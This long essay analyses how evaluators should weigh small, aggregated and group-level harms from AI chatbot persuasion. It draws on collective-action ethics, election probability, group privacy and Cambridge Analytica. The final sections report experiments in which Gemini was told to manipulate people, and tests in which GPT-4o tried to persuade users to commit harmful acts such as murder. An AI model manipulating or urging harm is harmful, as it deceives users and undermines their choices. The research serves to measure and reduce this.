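Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "exactly as painful as". If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, the first is exactly as painful as the third. A victim who goes from no pain to agony must therefore pass through at least one state that is not exactly as painful as the one before. The victim may be unable to tell which, but Hedden sees no reason to measure what people feel by what they can detect. Two objects can differ in temperature even if a thermometer reads the same for both. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling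 and Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen Barnett's argument and derive from it the same claim about equal suffering, but they suggest how an opponent could resist it.

Barnett and Hedden make the more convincing case about suffering, mainly because it is hard to explain how moving people around a staircase could relieve anyone's thirst. An evaluator should also be careful about the limits of detection. If a survey finds no change in users' opinions, the change may be zero or just too small for the survey to detect, and with 100 million users the difference is important.

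Even so, a tiny effect might matter less than in proportion to its size. Barnett notes that giving a whole pint to one thirsty person can seem more valuable than giving one drop to each of 10,000, even if both relieve the same total amount of suffering. Someone who agrees could add up the savers' losses and still think it worse to rob one family of its home than to spread losses of the same total value over millions of people.

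### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, makes a different objection to Kagan, which is that even if every collective harm has a trigger, people often know they are nowhere near it. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the extra 5,000. Given his sales record, the chance that exactly 18,001 people will buy a shirt this month is far lower, so the expected effect of buying one is practically zero.

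Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer, which absorbs small changes in demand before they can affect production. Budolfson finds buffers throughout real supply chains. Shops sell old meat to dog-food plants, for example, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less. Budolfson argues that as long as buffers reliably exist, the expected effect of one purchase is closer to zero than to the average effect of all purchases.

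Hedden replies that buffers move triggers further apart without removing them. The chance of reaching one falls, but the effect of reaching it normally rises to compensate. A slightly lower price for beef may not change the number of cattle this year, but it lowers profits, which could lead a rancher to raise fewer cattle next year or switch to sheep. The T-shirt purchase is so ineffective because the buyer knows Richard's stock, his sales record and the number that would make him print more. Shoppers have no such knowledge about chickens, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts do. Without it, the expected effect of a purchase stays close to the average effect.

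Hedden is more persuasive about supply chains, but concedes that no argument made before the facts are known can guarantee the result, and that elections are different. Everyone knows how many votes it takes to win, and polls show roughly how close each candidate is. A large lead in the polls is a buffer, like Richard's spare shirts. A high vaccination rate can be one too, since a town where almost every child is immune can absorb a few more refusals, unlike one that is barely preventing outbreaks.

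### How likely a small shift is to change an election

Suppose a chatbot shifts the margin between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points. In an election with 10 million voters this is 20,000 votes, which takes 10,000 people switching sides, or one voter in a thousand. The shift changes the winner only if the candidate it helps would otherwise have lost by less than 0.2 points. The probability of this is approximately:

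chance of changing the winner = shift in the margin × probability per point of a near-tie

The second term depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecast is a tie and its error follows a bell curve with an SD of 4 points. The probability per point at the top of the curve is 1 divided by (SD × √(2π)), or about 0.1, so the result has about a 10% chance of falling in any particular one-point range close to a tie. The chance that the chatbot changes the winner is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

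If one candidate is expected to win by 15 points, a near-tie would require a very large forecast error. An expected lead multiplies the chance that the chatbot changes the winner by *e* raised to the power of −lead² ÷ (2 × SD²). For a 15-point lead this factor is about 0.0009, and the chance for the same chatbot falls to about 2 in 100,000. A smaller lead matters much less. With an SD of 4, the 4.9-point lead that polls gave Joe Biden in Pennsylvania in 2020 only roughly halves the chance. Antognini uses the same kind of formula to estimate the value of a single vote in that race.

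| Expected lead | SD of the forecast | Chance that a 0.2-point shift changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 2% |
| 4.9 points | 4 points | 0.9% |
| 15 points | 4 points | 0.002% |
| None | 8 points | 1% |
| 15 points | 8 points | 0.17% |

Kagan's shopper treats every possible total as equally likely. Someone equally ignorant about an election would treat every margin as equally likely, from a 100-point defeat to a 100-point victory. A 0.2-point shift would then have a 0.2 in 200 chance of changing the winner, or 1 in 1,000. The chance is 20 times higher if the forecast is a tie and 50 times lower if it shows a 15-point lead. Budolfson is right that information can make the expected effect of a small change much smaller than an average would suggest, but it can also make the effect much larger, as it does in a close election. Kagan can accept both results because he already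 makes an exception for shoppers who know what the total will be.

The last two rows of the table show why Hedden's point about ignorance matters. If the forecast is twice as uncertain, the chance in the tied race halves, but the chance in the lopsided race rises almost a hundredfold. An evaluator who dismisses a small shift because one candidate is far ahead is therefore relying heavily on the accuracy of the polls. The 2 in 100,000 is also less trustworthy than the 2%, because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, and real forecasts may be badly wrong more often than that.

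A developer whose chatbot is popular in many countries takes these chances repeatedly, as Parfit's engineers do. A 0.2-point shift in each of 50 tied elections would change one winner on average, compared with 0.001 winners if the elections had 15-point leads.

Parfit calls the two candidates Superior and Inferior, but an evaluator may not know which is which. Hedden notes that voters must discount the value of a vote by their doubts about which candidate is better, and the same discount applies to estimates of the harm from a chatbot's influence. If that influence is as likely to help the better candidate as the worse one, the expected harm from bad policies could be zero even though it has a 2% chance of changing the winner.

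### Whose act it is

The bandits, the torturers and the shoppers each control only a small part of what happens, but a developer decides how its model should behave and releases it to everyone at once. Its act is the whole policy, so it can't say that the act makes no difference. To measure the difference, an evaluator should compare the world in which the developer releases the model with one in which it releases a less slanted version. In the tied election, the difference is a 2% chance of a different winner.

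The developer is more like a leader who orders every bandit to take one bean from every plate than like one of the bandits. We can see that the leader has stolen a hundred lunches without relying on the principle of divisibility or on a theory of what groups do together, the kind of theory Parfit gave up on.

In 1984 Parfit held that people are to blame for their part in a collective harm only if they knew the facts and believed that enough others would act the same way. A company might similarly say that it did not know its model was slanted. But a company can test its model on thousands of people before release, while a user sees only their own conversations. This is a reason to measure small effects even when nobody is sure what to do about them.

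Parfit adds up benefits and subtracts losses, so if a chatbot persuades many parents to vaccinate their children, every illness prevented counts in its favor. The view avoids treating every successful health campaign as harmful. It also implies that a chatbot could deceive people without being at fault, as long as the total benefits exceeded the total losses.

The excuse that an act makes no difference can also be made for a single conversation. Suppose the 0.2-point shift comes from a million conversations, each of which makes one voter one percentage point more likely to switch. In the tied election, one such conversation has about a 1 in 50 million chance of changing the winner. Together, the million have a 2% chance, so Kagan's reasoning works here, and each conversation accounts for a millionth of the expected effect. But if evaluators judge transcripts one at a time and pass each one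 whose effect is trivial, they could pass all million. They need to look for a tendency across the whole set. By contrast, a developer who writes a rule for how the model should reply is deciding how it will act in all the conversations, even if the rule mentions only one reply.

Individual users can also make the excuse that their effect is too small to matter, since someone who lets a chatbot influence their vote without checking what it told them will almost certainly not change the result. Barnett argues in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that a single vote can be worth the trouble if the better candidate's victory would benefit the average citizen by at least twice the burden of voting, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. If so, spending a few minutes checking the chatbot's claims could be worthwhile too. Liron and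 Enoch reply in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* that Barnett accepts a key premise too readily, though they agree that people are too quick to dismiss such votes as pointless. Either way, asking every user to be more careful is a much less reliable remedy than asking one developer to change its model.

The excuse is hardest to assess when several companies are involved. Suppose that two companies' chatbots favour the rival of the candidate who leads by 150,000 votes. If each moves the margin by 100,000 votes, the rival wins, but would have lost if either company's chatbot had had no effect. On Parfit's test, each company has changed who won, although neither could have done so alone. If each instead moves the margin by 200,000 votes, either would have been enough, and each company can truthfully say that the rival would have won without it.

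Parfit compares this situation to two people shooting the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that both act wrongly because they kill the victim together, but he later withdrew this kind of argument. Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, argues that a person has no reason to make a futile gesture when everyone else is certain to cause a harm anyway, and that the fault lies with the others. That seems right when the others are certain to act and succeed, but two AI companies are rarely in that position before an election. Neither knows how far the other's chatbot will move voters or how close the race will be, so each should estimate the chance that its own influence will change the result, using a forecast that includes its rival's influence.

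A company might also say that if it withdrew its chatbot, users would switch to another that was just as slanted. Glover discusses this excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", and accepts that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference to the outcome. The company would need evidence that its users would switch and that the other chatbot would influence them as much. Google's framework avoids the issue by measuring a model's additional harm against a world without generative AI, and so without rival chatbots. A regulator can avoid it more directly by setting one rule for every company, so that no rival is left to supply the same slant. The regulator is then responsible for the combined effect of all the chatbots, just as a single developer is responsible for the effect of its own.

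## The view that the harm falls on a group

The victims of mass persuasion discussed so far have been individual people, such as savers who each lose $2 a year or patients whose medical programme ends. Some privacy scholars think a group can be a victim too. They defend group privacy, the claim that a group has privacy interests beyond the sum of its members' interests. Most of them write about data rather than persuasion, but they face a similar puzzle, because a company can learn a lot about a group without taking much interest in anyone in it.

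### Groups that nobody joined

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) observe in *Group Privacy* that companies and governments now analyse data mainly to learn about types of people. An advertiser may not care who Alice is, only whether she owns a cat or has a particular disease. Privacy law mostly protects information that identifies a person, so it does little for Alice if nobody needs her name. Floridi compares most people to sardines. Each sardine may think the fishermen are after it, but they want the whole shoal, so protecting the shoal may be the only way to protect the sardine.

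Many of these groups exist only because software created them. In their chapter, Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson give the example of men aged 26 to 35 who earn between £40,000 and £50,000, live in households without children and have downloaded more than five unsolicited recommendations from Spotify in six months. These men have never met as a group, don't know the group exists and may drop out of it next month without noticing. Unlike a trade union, they can't object together to the way a company treats them, even if an insurer decides to charge all of them more.

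Floridi uses a pile of library books to explain what it might mean for such a group to have a right. Sceptics about group rights think that rights belong only to members, just as each book has an author but the pile does not. Moderates think that a group has a right only because its members do, just as the pile can burn only because the books can. Strong supporters think that some rights belong to the group as a whole, just as the pile is too heavy for one person to lift although no single book is heavy.

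Floridi accepts the moderate view for some cases and the strong view for others. A California law lets people under 18 delete what they have posted online, and young people have this right as a group only because each of them has it. But mourners at a private funeral want to grieve together without strangers present, and it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to a private funeral.

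### How a few people's data exposes everyone else

Privacy law has traditionally relied on consent, in which a company explains what it wants to do with someone's data and the person agrees or refuses. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that this cannot work when a company can use data from people who agree to learn about people who refuse. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Target identified the distinctive shopping habits of women on its baby shower registry and looked for them in other customers' records. It could then predict that a woman was pregnant even if she had never told the company. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who disclose information make the choice for everyone else.

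Suppose 20,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users take a personality test, and the developer learns from them how anxious people tend to phrase their questions. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled, so it grows by about 0.0025% if one volunteer withdraws and by 41% if half of them do. Even with half the volunteers gone, the developer can still make predictions about the other 9.98 million users. Refusing to take the test therefore protects almost nobody, including the person who refuses. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, a refusal loses its value as the people who consent become more representative of the whole population. If the volunteers are unusual, the developer's predictions about everyone else will be less accurate, but it may act on them anyway.

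The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls what these users lose predictive privacy. On his account, someone violates it by predicting sensitive information about a person from other people's data, against the person's will or without their knowledge, and using the prediction in a way that affects anyone's wellbeing or freedom. The prediction need not be correct, so a woman whom Target wrongly takes to be pregnant can object as well.

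The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen draws a more general conclusion, that data is a relation between people as well as between a person and a company. As Smuha (2021) summarises the point in *Beyond the individual*, a company can use one person's data to target another, even if it holds no similar data about the second person. The volunteers in the personality test did nothing unusual by agreeing to it, and each could truthfully say that the developer would have managed without them. They are much like the bandits who each take one bean. A stricter consent form would not protect the people targeted using the volunteers' data, because they are not the ones who sign it.

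### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known attempt to use such predictions in politics began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid Facebook users to take a personality test through an app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the app might have reached the data of up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed it. Kogan supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

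Collecting the friends' data without asking them was an ordinary breach of privacy. Kogan's next step is closer to the concerns of group privacy. The friends had not taken the test, so his team predicted their personalities from the pages they had liked on Facebook, using patterns learned from the people who had taken it. Facebook stopped apps from collecting friends' data, but that doesn't prevent this kind of prediction, because anyone who lawfully holds a list of what a person likes can apply the same patterns to it.

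There is only weak evidence that any of this changed votes. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported in 2020 that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data had trained the models, and that some people inside the company had doubted them. Even an accurate personality score could change votes only if someone used it to write a message that suited the voter's personality and worked better than the one the campaign would otherwise have sent. Nobody has published an experiment that compares voters whom Cambridge Analytica targeted with similar voters whom it left alone.

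Some better evidence comes from shopping. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes typical of extraverts or introverts to choose who saw which advertisements for beauty products. People were about 50% more likely to buy something if the advertisement suited their predicted personality. But only 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people reached bought anything, so the 50% increase applies to a purchase rate of about one in 8,000. Facebook's software also influenced which people in each audience saw the advertisements, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

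Smuha writes that the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how companies can use psychological targeting "with the aim of influencing election outcomes". That describes the aim fairly, but if the wrong lies in changing an election, nobody has shown that it happened. The company had already done wrong before anyone saw an advertisement if the wrong is predicting people's personalities without their knowledge.

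### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests and distinguishes three kinds that AI can cause. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a black man whom a biased facial recognition system mistakes for a suspect. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone who suffers them. Societal harm is a setback to an interest of society as a whole. One example is the interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally, which people share even if they never encounter the facial recognition system.

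The distinction works for persuasion too. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong election date to people who write to it in Spanish. A voter who turns up a day late suffers individual harm, and if 50,000 voters do so, they suffer collective harm. Everyone in the country, including people who have never used the chatbot, then has a government chosen in an election that excluded some citizens. This is a societal harm even if the missing votes would not have changed the winner.

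Collective harm in Smuha's sense is a total, so anyone who adds up small harms already counts it. The group view adds societal harm. But society as a whole is a different victim from the group a company has profiled. The Spanish speakers in the example have a complaint that other citizens lack, because the chatbot misled them in particular. An evaluator could miss that complaint by looking only at the country as a whole, or miss everybody else's by looking only at Spanish speakers.

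Smuha also gives three reasons why people who can sue only over harm to themselves will rarely stop a societal harm. They may not know that an AI system has affected them, or be able to prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, although they can't agree on behalf of the people it affects indirectly. All three reasons apply to a popular chatbot with a slight political slant, because its users can't see the slant, lose little by it, and like the chatbot.

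*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds the same weakness in European rules on AI. The rules mainly address illegal content, identifiable incidents and clear harm to individuals. A system that ranks, recommends and nudges can gradually change behaviour across a population without breaking any of these rules. Even the AI Act's reference to harm to a "group of persons" applies only if a banned technique caused the harm.

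### From privacy to persuasion

One part of the privacy argument applies easily to AI persuasion. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, so if a certain style of argument impresses the raters, the model can learn to use it with everyone. A user who doesn't let a developer train on their chats still talks to a model trained on other people's. The model might also learn that nurses and farmers respond to different appeals, and recognise a nurse from how she writes. Taylor and colleagues expected something like this in 2017, when they wrote that influence based on large datasets was as likely to work on a population as on an individual.

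But persuasion, unlike privacy, concerns influence rather than information. A bank that predicts an applicant won't repay a loan can refuse it based on that prediction alone, and the applicant has no say. Someone who predicts that nurses will respond to an appeal to duty must still make the appeal, and it may not change the nurses' minds. An evaluator therefore cannot infer persuasive harm from accurate profiling, as the Cambridge Analytica case illustrates.

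The two cases also differ in consent. The women Target scored never asked it to guess whether they were pregnant, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for the best case against a tax has asked to hear an argument. The privacy argument fits better when users don't know about the attempt to persuade them, as in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

Floridi's theory of privacy offers a way to connect privacy with persuasion. It holds that a person or group partly consists of information, and that privacy protects them from unknown, unwanted or unintended changes to who they are. Someone can breach their privacy by taking information from them or by forcing unwanted information on them. Floridi's examples of forced information include brainwashing, junk mail and a stranger talking loudly on the phone. The theory would count some persuasion as a breach of privacy, but it covers far too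 much. Bad news is often unwanted and can change how people see themselves, yet a doctor who delivers it has not necessarily invaded anyone's privacy.

A right not to be the subject of predictions would also be too broad. Researchers learned that smoking causes cancer by studying some smokers and drawing conclusions about the rest. If smokers as a group could have vetoed those conclusions, perhaps because they feared higher insurance premiums, many more people would have died. A chatbot that learns from a few patients how to explain a treatment clearly can help millions of others, and it relies on the same kind of inference from a few people to many that Target used.

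Autonomy is a more promising link. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that targeting people through the groups they belong to can impair their autonomy even if they stay anonymous. This seems right, but the complaint is then about interference with people's decisions, which would be just as serious if the persuader had guessed what would work without using any data. The literature on group privacy explains how a system can learn to influence people who never agreed to help it, but not when that influence is wrong.

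### Whether a group can be a victim

A sceptic can object that harm to a group is nothing more than harm to its members. If every Spanish-speaking voter were unharmed, it is hard to see what could be bad for Spanish speakers as a group. Taylor and colleagues reply that a set of light things, such as a pile of books, can be heavy. But the weight of the pile is exactly the sum of the weights of its books. As books are added, the pile eventually becomes too heavy for a person to lift, which is a threshold outcome like an election. The example supports adding up small effects better than it supports the idea that the group is a separate victim. The private funeral is a better example, because nobody can divide its privacy into shares among the mourners.

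Even if the sceptic is right, harm may reach members only through the group. Suppose a union needs 7,000 of its 10,000 members to join a strike, and 7,200 intend to. A chatbot makes each member slightly less willing, so only 6,800 will join, and the union loses its bargaining power. The loss matters because the members will earn less, just as the sceptic would say. But an evaluator who asked each member how much the chatbot had changed their views would find very little change. To discover the harm, the evaluator would have to ask what the union could still do.

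Another objection is that the groups algorithms create are too fluid to hold rights. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and 30 people can form more than a billion. Bart van der Sloot, another editor of the volume, notes that a company can create a profile in a split second and change who fits it every day. The members may also want different things. One sports fan may enjoy a news site tailored to a profile of male conservative sports fans, while another who fits the profile equally well may find the tailoring insulting.

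Floridi replies that nobody needs to list every possible group before protecting any of them. Someone has a purpose first, and that purpose determines the group. When people alleged that certain Electrolux clothes dryers could catch fire, everyone who had bought one between 2002 and 2011 became a group for a lawsuit, although they had nothing else in common. Similarly, a company that targets anxious users has already defined the group that may complain. This works well once somebody has noticed the problem, but a slight change in the opinions of anxious people is much easier to miss than a dryer fire, so somebody would have to go looking for it.

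The fluidity of groups is a smaller problem for an evaluator than for a judge. Medical researchers report how a drug affects people over 75 without deciding whether they have rights as a group, and an evaluator can report a chatbot's effects on a group in the same way.

The remaining objection is that nobody has standing, which is the right to bring a case before a court. The European Convention on Human Rights allows groups to complain about violations. In practice, as van der Sloot explains, the European Court of Human Rights does not let a group defend its own interest in privacy, and it normally expects complainants to show that they have suffered personally. A new right for groups might not change much. Data-Pop Alliance, a research organisation working on data and development, points out that such a right protects people only if their group has a legal identity and can go to court,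 and anxious chatbot users have no such group.

Taylor and colleagues suggest letting data protection authorities investigate before a company processes any data, without waiting for a complaint. Smuha borrows from environmental law, which faced the same difficulty with pollution that harms everyone a little. Companies would have to assess an AI system's effects on society and let the public comment, independent bodies would monitor those effects, and people could go to court without first proving that they had suffered harm themselves. European law has moved some way in this direction. The AI Act has an open complaints procedure, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. Kommerskollegium proposes no new laws, only better enforcement of these two. Lack of standing is therefore a good objection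 to relying on lawsuits by groups, but not to measuring what happens to groups, since an evaluation does not need a plaintiff.

### What the view asks of an evaluation

Anyone who takes harm to groups seriously will want an evaluation to report effects by subgroup as well as on average, because a small average can hide a large effect on a minority. Opposite effects can disappear altogether, as in this hypothetical experiment on support for a policy, in which supporters and opponents are equally numerous:

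| Participants | Control group's average | Chat group's average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who already lean in favour | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| People who already lean against | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, but the gap between the two sides has grown from 20 points to 28. An evaluator who reported only the average would pass a chatbot that was dividing the public.

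Estimates for subgroups are less precise because they rest on fewer people. If the experiment has 2,000 participants and answers within each group have an SD of 30 points, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for the whole sample, 3.7 points for half the participants and 8.3 points for a group that makes up a tenth. The evaluator could barely detect the four-point effects in the table, and would probably miss one that size in a small religious minority. To protect such minorities, evaluators would have to recruit many more people from them than a random sample contains.

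Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a chatbot has no effect on anyone and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Evaluators can limit this by naming the subgroups they care about before they see the results. They should at least include subgroups based on people's prior views, since they need these to tell whether a chatbot is polarizing the public.

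An evaluator can also look for groups that nobody has thought to name by copying what a persuader would do. The evaluator uses half of the participants to learn which kinds of people respond most strongly, then checks whether the same kinds of people in the other half also respond strongly. If they do, someone could use the pattern on millions of people who never took part. Otherwise, there is much less reason to worry that someone using that system could apply what they learn from a few people to many.

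Evaluators who don't know what the subgroups are can also compare how widely opinions vary in the chat and control groups. A clear difference in spread would show that the chatbot affects some people differently from others, but equal spreads would not prove that everyone reacted in the same way. In the table's example, the SD across all participants rises from 31.6 to 33.1, a difference too small to detect reliably with 2,000 participants.

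Besides measuring the variety of arguments in public debate, an evaluator could look for damage to shared goods by studying whether supporters of rival parties still accept the same election results, or whether a community can still organise a strike or a protest. These surveys should include people who don't use the chatbot, because societal harm affects them too. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that authorities might assess risks only for whole populations and then claim to have respected everyone's rights. Evaluators should therefore report results for individuals as well as for groups.

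Subgroup results could also be misused, because a table showing which argument works best on which minority would help anyone who wanted to manipulate that minority. An evaluator could publish how much the effects differ between groups but give the wording of the most effective messages only to the developer and the regulator.

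## The view that the method of influence should be judged, not its effect

An evaluator who counts only substantial effects, adds up small ones or looks for harm to groups has to measure how far a system has moved people. But some influence seems objectionable regardless of its effect. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that her polling station has closed, and she checks the address and votes anyway. The lie didn't stop her from voting, but she can still object to being lied to. On this view, an evaluator should count lies, threats, guilt trips and similar methods against a system whether or not they work. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide whether ten million slight changes of opinion add up to a serious harm.

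### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide, from outcome harm, which is a bad result of persuasion, such as an injury or a lost investment. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm, while honest persuasion can cause only outcome harm, as in the example of the child with an allergy. They treat manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, although something more important can outweigh it.

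Proponents of this view give several reasons for judging the method. People disagree less about whether gaslighting is wrong than about whether a particular opinion is harmful. Outcomes also vary from person to person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can examine how a model talks before releasing it, but the consequences come later and have many causes. Finally, manipulation leaves people less able to choose well, so reducing it should prevent some bad outcomes too.

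It is less clear that a failed attempt harms anyone. The voter who checked the address reasoned well. She can object that someone tried to trick her, but it is more natural to call that a wrong than a harm. An evaluator who only wants a list of things a model must not do can ignore the difference, but it matters to one who has to rank manipulation against other risks, because it is hard to weigh a wrong that leaves no damage against an injury.

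Google DeepMind has not settled the point either. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm. But in the company's announcement of their study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) defines harmful manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". Neither a failed attempt nor tricking someone into a good choice would meet that definition.

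### Six mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues sort the ways a chatbot can persuade into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, fearmongering, scapegoating, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
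| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Cherry-picking facts, anchoring people on a first figure | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to a user's views or personality | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because honest persuaders also choose reasons that matter to their audience. A chatbot can recommend the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its low emissions without misleading either. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, as when a chatbot works out that a user is anxious and then frightens them. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the ranking is inexact and invite others to contest it.

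### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues built their nine experiments around the difference between process and outcome. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India for studies of policy, finance and health. About a third read information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro. The model had instructions to manipulate in about half of those conversations ("explicit steering") and instructions not to deceive in the others ("non-explicit steering").

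In the behavioural tests, participants believed that money was at stake. In the American finance study, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then divided it again after the chat or the cards. They could then keep an extra $1 or stake it on their chosen strategy, which might double or halve it. In the health studies, people compared two dietary supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements. They kept the stakes low partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

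These percentages are calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers people who at first disagreed with the side the chatbot or cards took. "Strengthened view" covers everyone else, and requires a move of at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini told not to deceive | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
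| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
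| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards, and 3.1 times as high with the other version. For policy, the odds ratios were 2.1 and 1.8. In health, Gemini had a significantly larger effect than the cards on only one measure, and only when instructed to manipulate. This may be partly because the cards, which were presented as reviews from other users, were unusually convincing. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Gemini changed behaviour less than belief, and the only significant effects on behaviour were on signing petitions and staking the bonus.

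Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for instance, they were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their views. An evaluator who estimated a chatbot's total effect by multiplying the effect measured in the US by its number of users worldwide could therefore be badly wrong.

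### Whether manipulative replies persuade more people

Instructions to manipulate significantly changed only three of the twelve outcomes: the strengthening of views in finance and both belief measures in health. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative replies only in the policy studies, where the instructions more than tripled the share of such replies but did not significantly change any outcome.

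Some techniques may even backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But these are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear mainly when it was already failing to persuade someone.

If manipulation often fails, an evaluator who measures only changes of opinion will miss much of it, which is a good reason to count it separately. Frequent failure also weakens the claim that reducing manipulation will prevent bad outcomes, because a developer could remove most of a model's manipulative replies and leave it almost as persuasive as before.

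A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out an effect that matters when millions of people use a system. On policy, 49% of the relevant participants changed sides after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 46% after talking to the other version. With only about 500 people in each group, the true effect of the instructions could be anywhere from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 10. If the increase were 3 points, manipulation would change the minds of 300,000 more people for every 10 million who started on the opposite side.

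Counts of manipulative replies are less reliable for borderline cases. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge matched expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline cases. When experts labelled a few cases from this set, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly worse than chance. This weakens the case for judging methods, which rested partly on the expectation that people would agree about them, because they seem to agree about very little beyond blatant manipulation.

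### Testing what a model will attempt

Other researchers do not measure whether persuasion succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to persuade someone when told to. GPT-4o plays a user who strongly disagrees with a statement, the model under test is told to change the user's mind, and another model judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to calls for murder. The judge agreed with human labels in 84% of a sample. It was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying, so the researchers record only whether it tried.

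GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with seriously harmful acts, such as planning a mass murder, but in 59 of 100 cases it tried to persuade the user to commit them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made such attempts in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro made them in about 90% of cases on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The low rates show that developers can train models to refuse. Other evaluators can repeat the test with *APE*, a ready-made version from the UK AI Security Institute.

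However, an attempt need not be manipulative to count as harmful in this test. A model that argued honestly for a harmful act would fail, while one that used guilt to promote a favourite dessert would not cause concern. Attempts are judged harmful by their goal, so the evaluator still has to decide which goals are bad, which is easy for murder but hard for a tax. Kowal and colleagues also defend counting failed attempts partly on the basis of effects, since an argument that fails with one person may succeed with a more vulnerable one, or at scale.

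Simulated users make such tests less expensive, and researchers now use them to compare many models. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models for manipulation, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-4o as both simulated user and judge. But a model may behave differently with real people. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of explicitly steered replies to simulated users, more than twice the rate with human participants.

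### What the view catches and what it misses

Judging methods works best against deception. An evaluator can fail a chatbot that gives Spanish speakers the wrong election date just by reading the reply, whether it misleads 50,000 voters or none. When a fault is common, judging methods can also require a much smaller sample than measuring effects. If a model manipulates in 2% of its replies, an evaluator who reads 500 replies will find about ten manipulative ones. An experiment would need nearly 20,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 52%.

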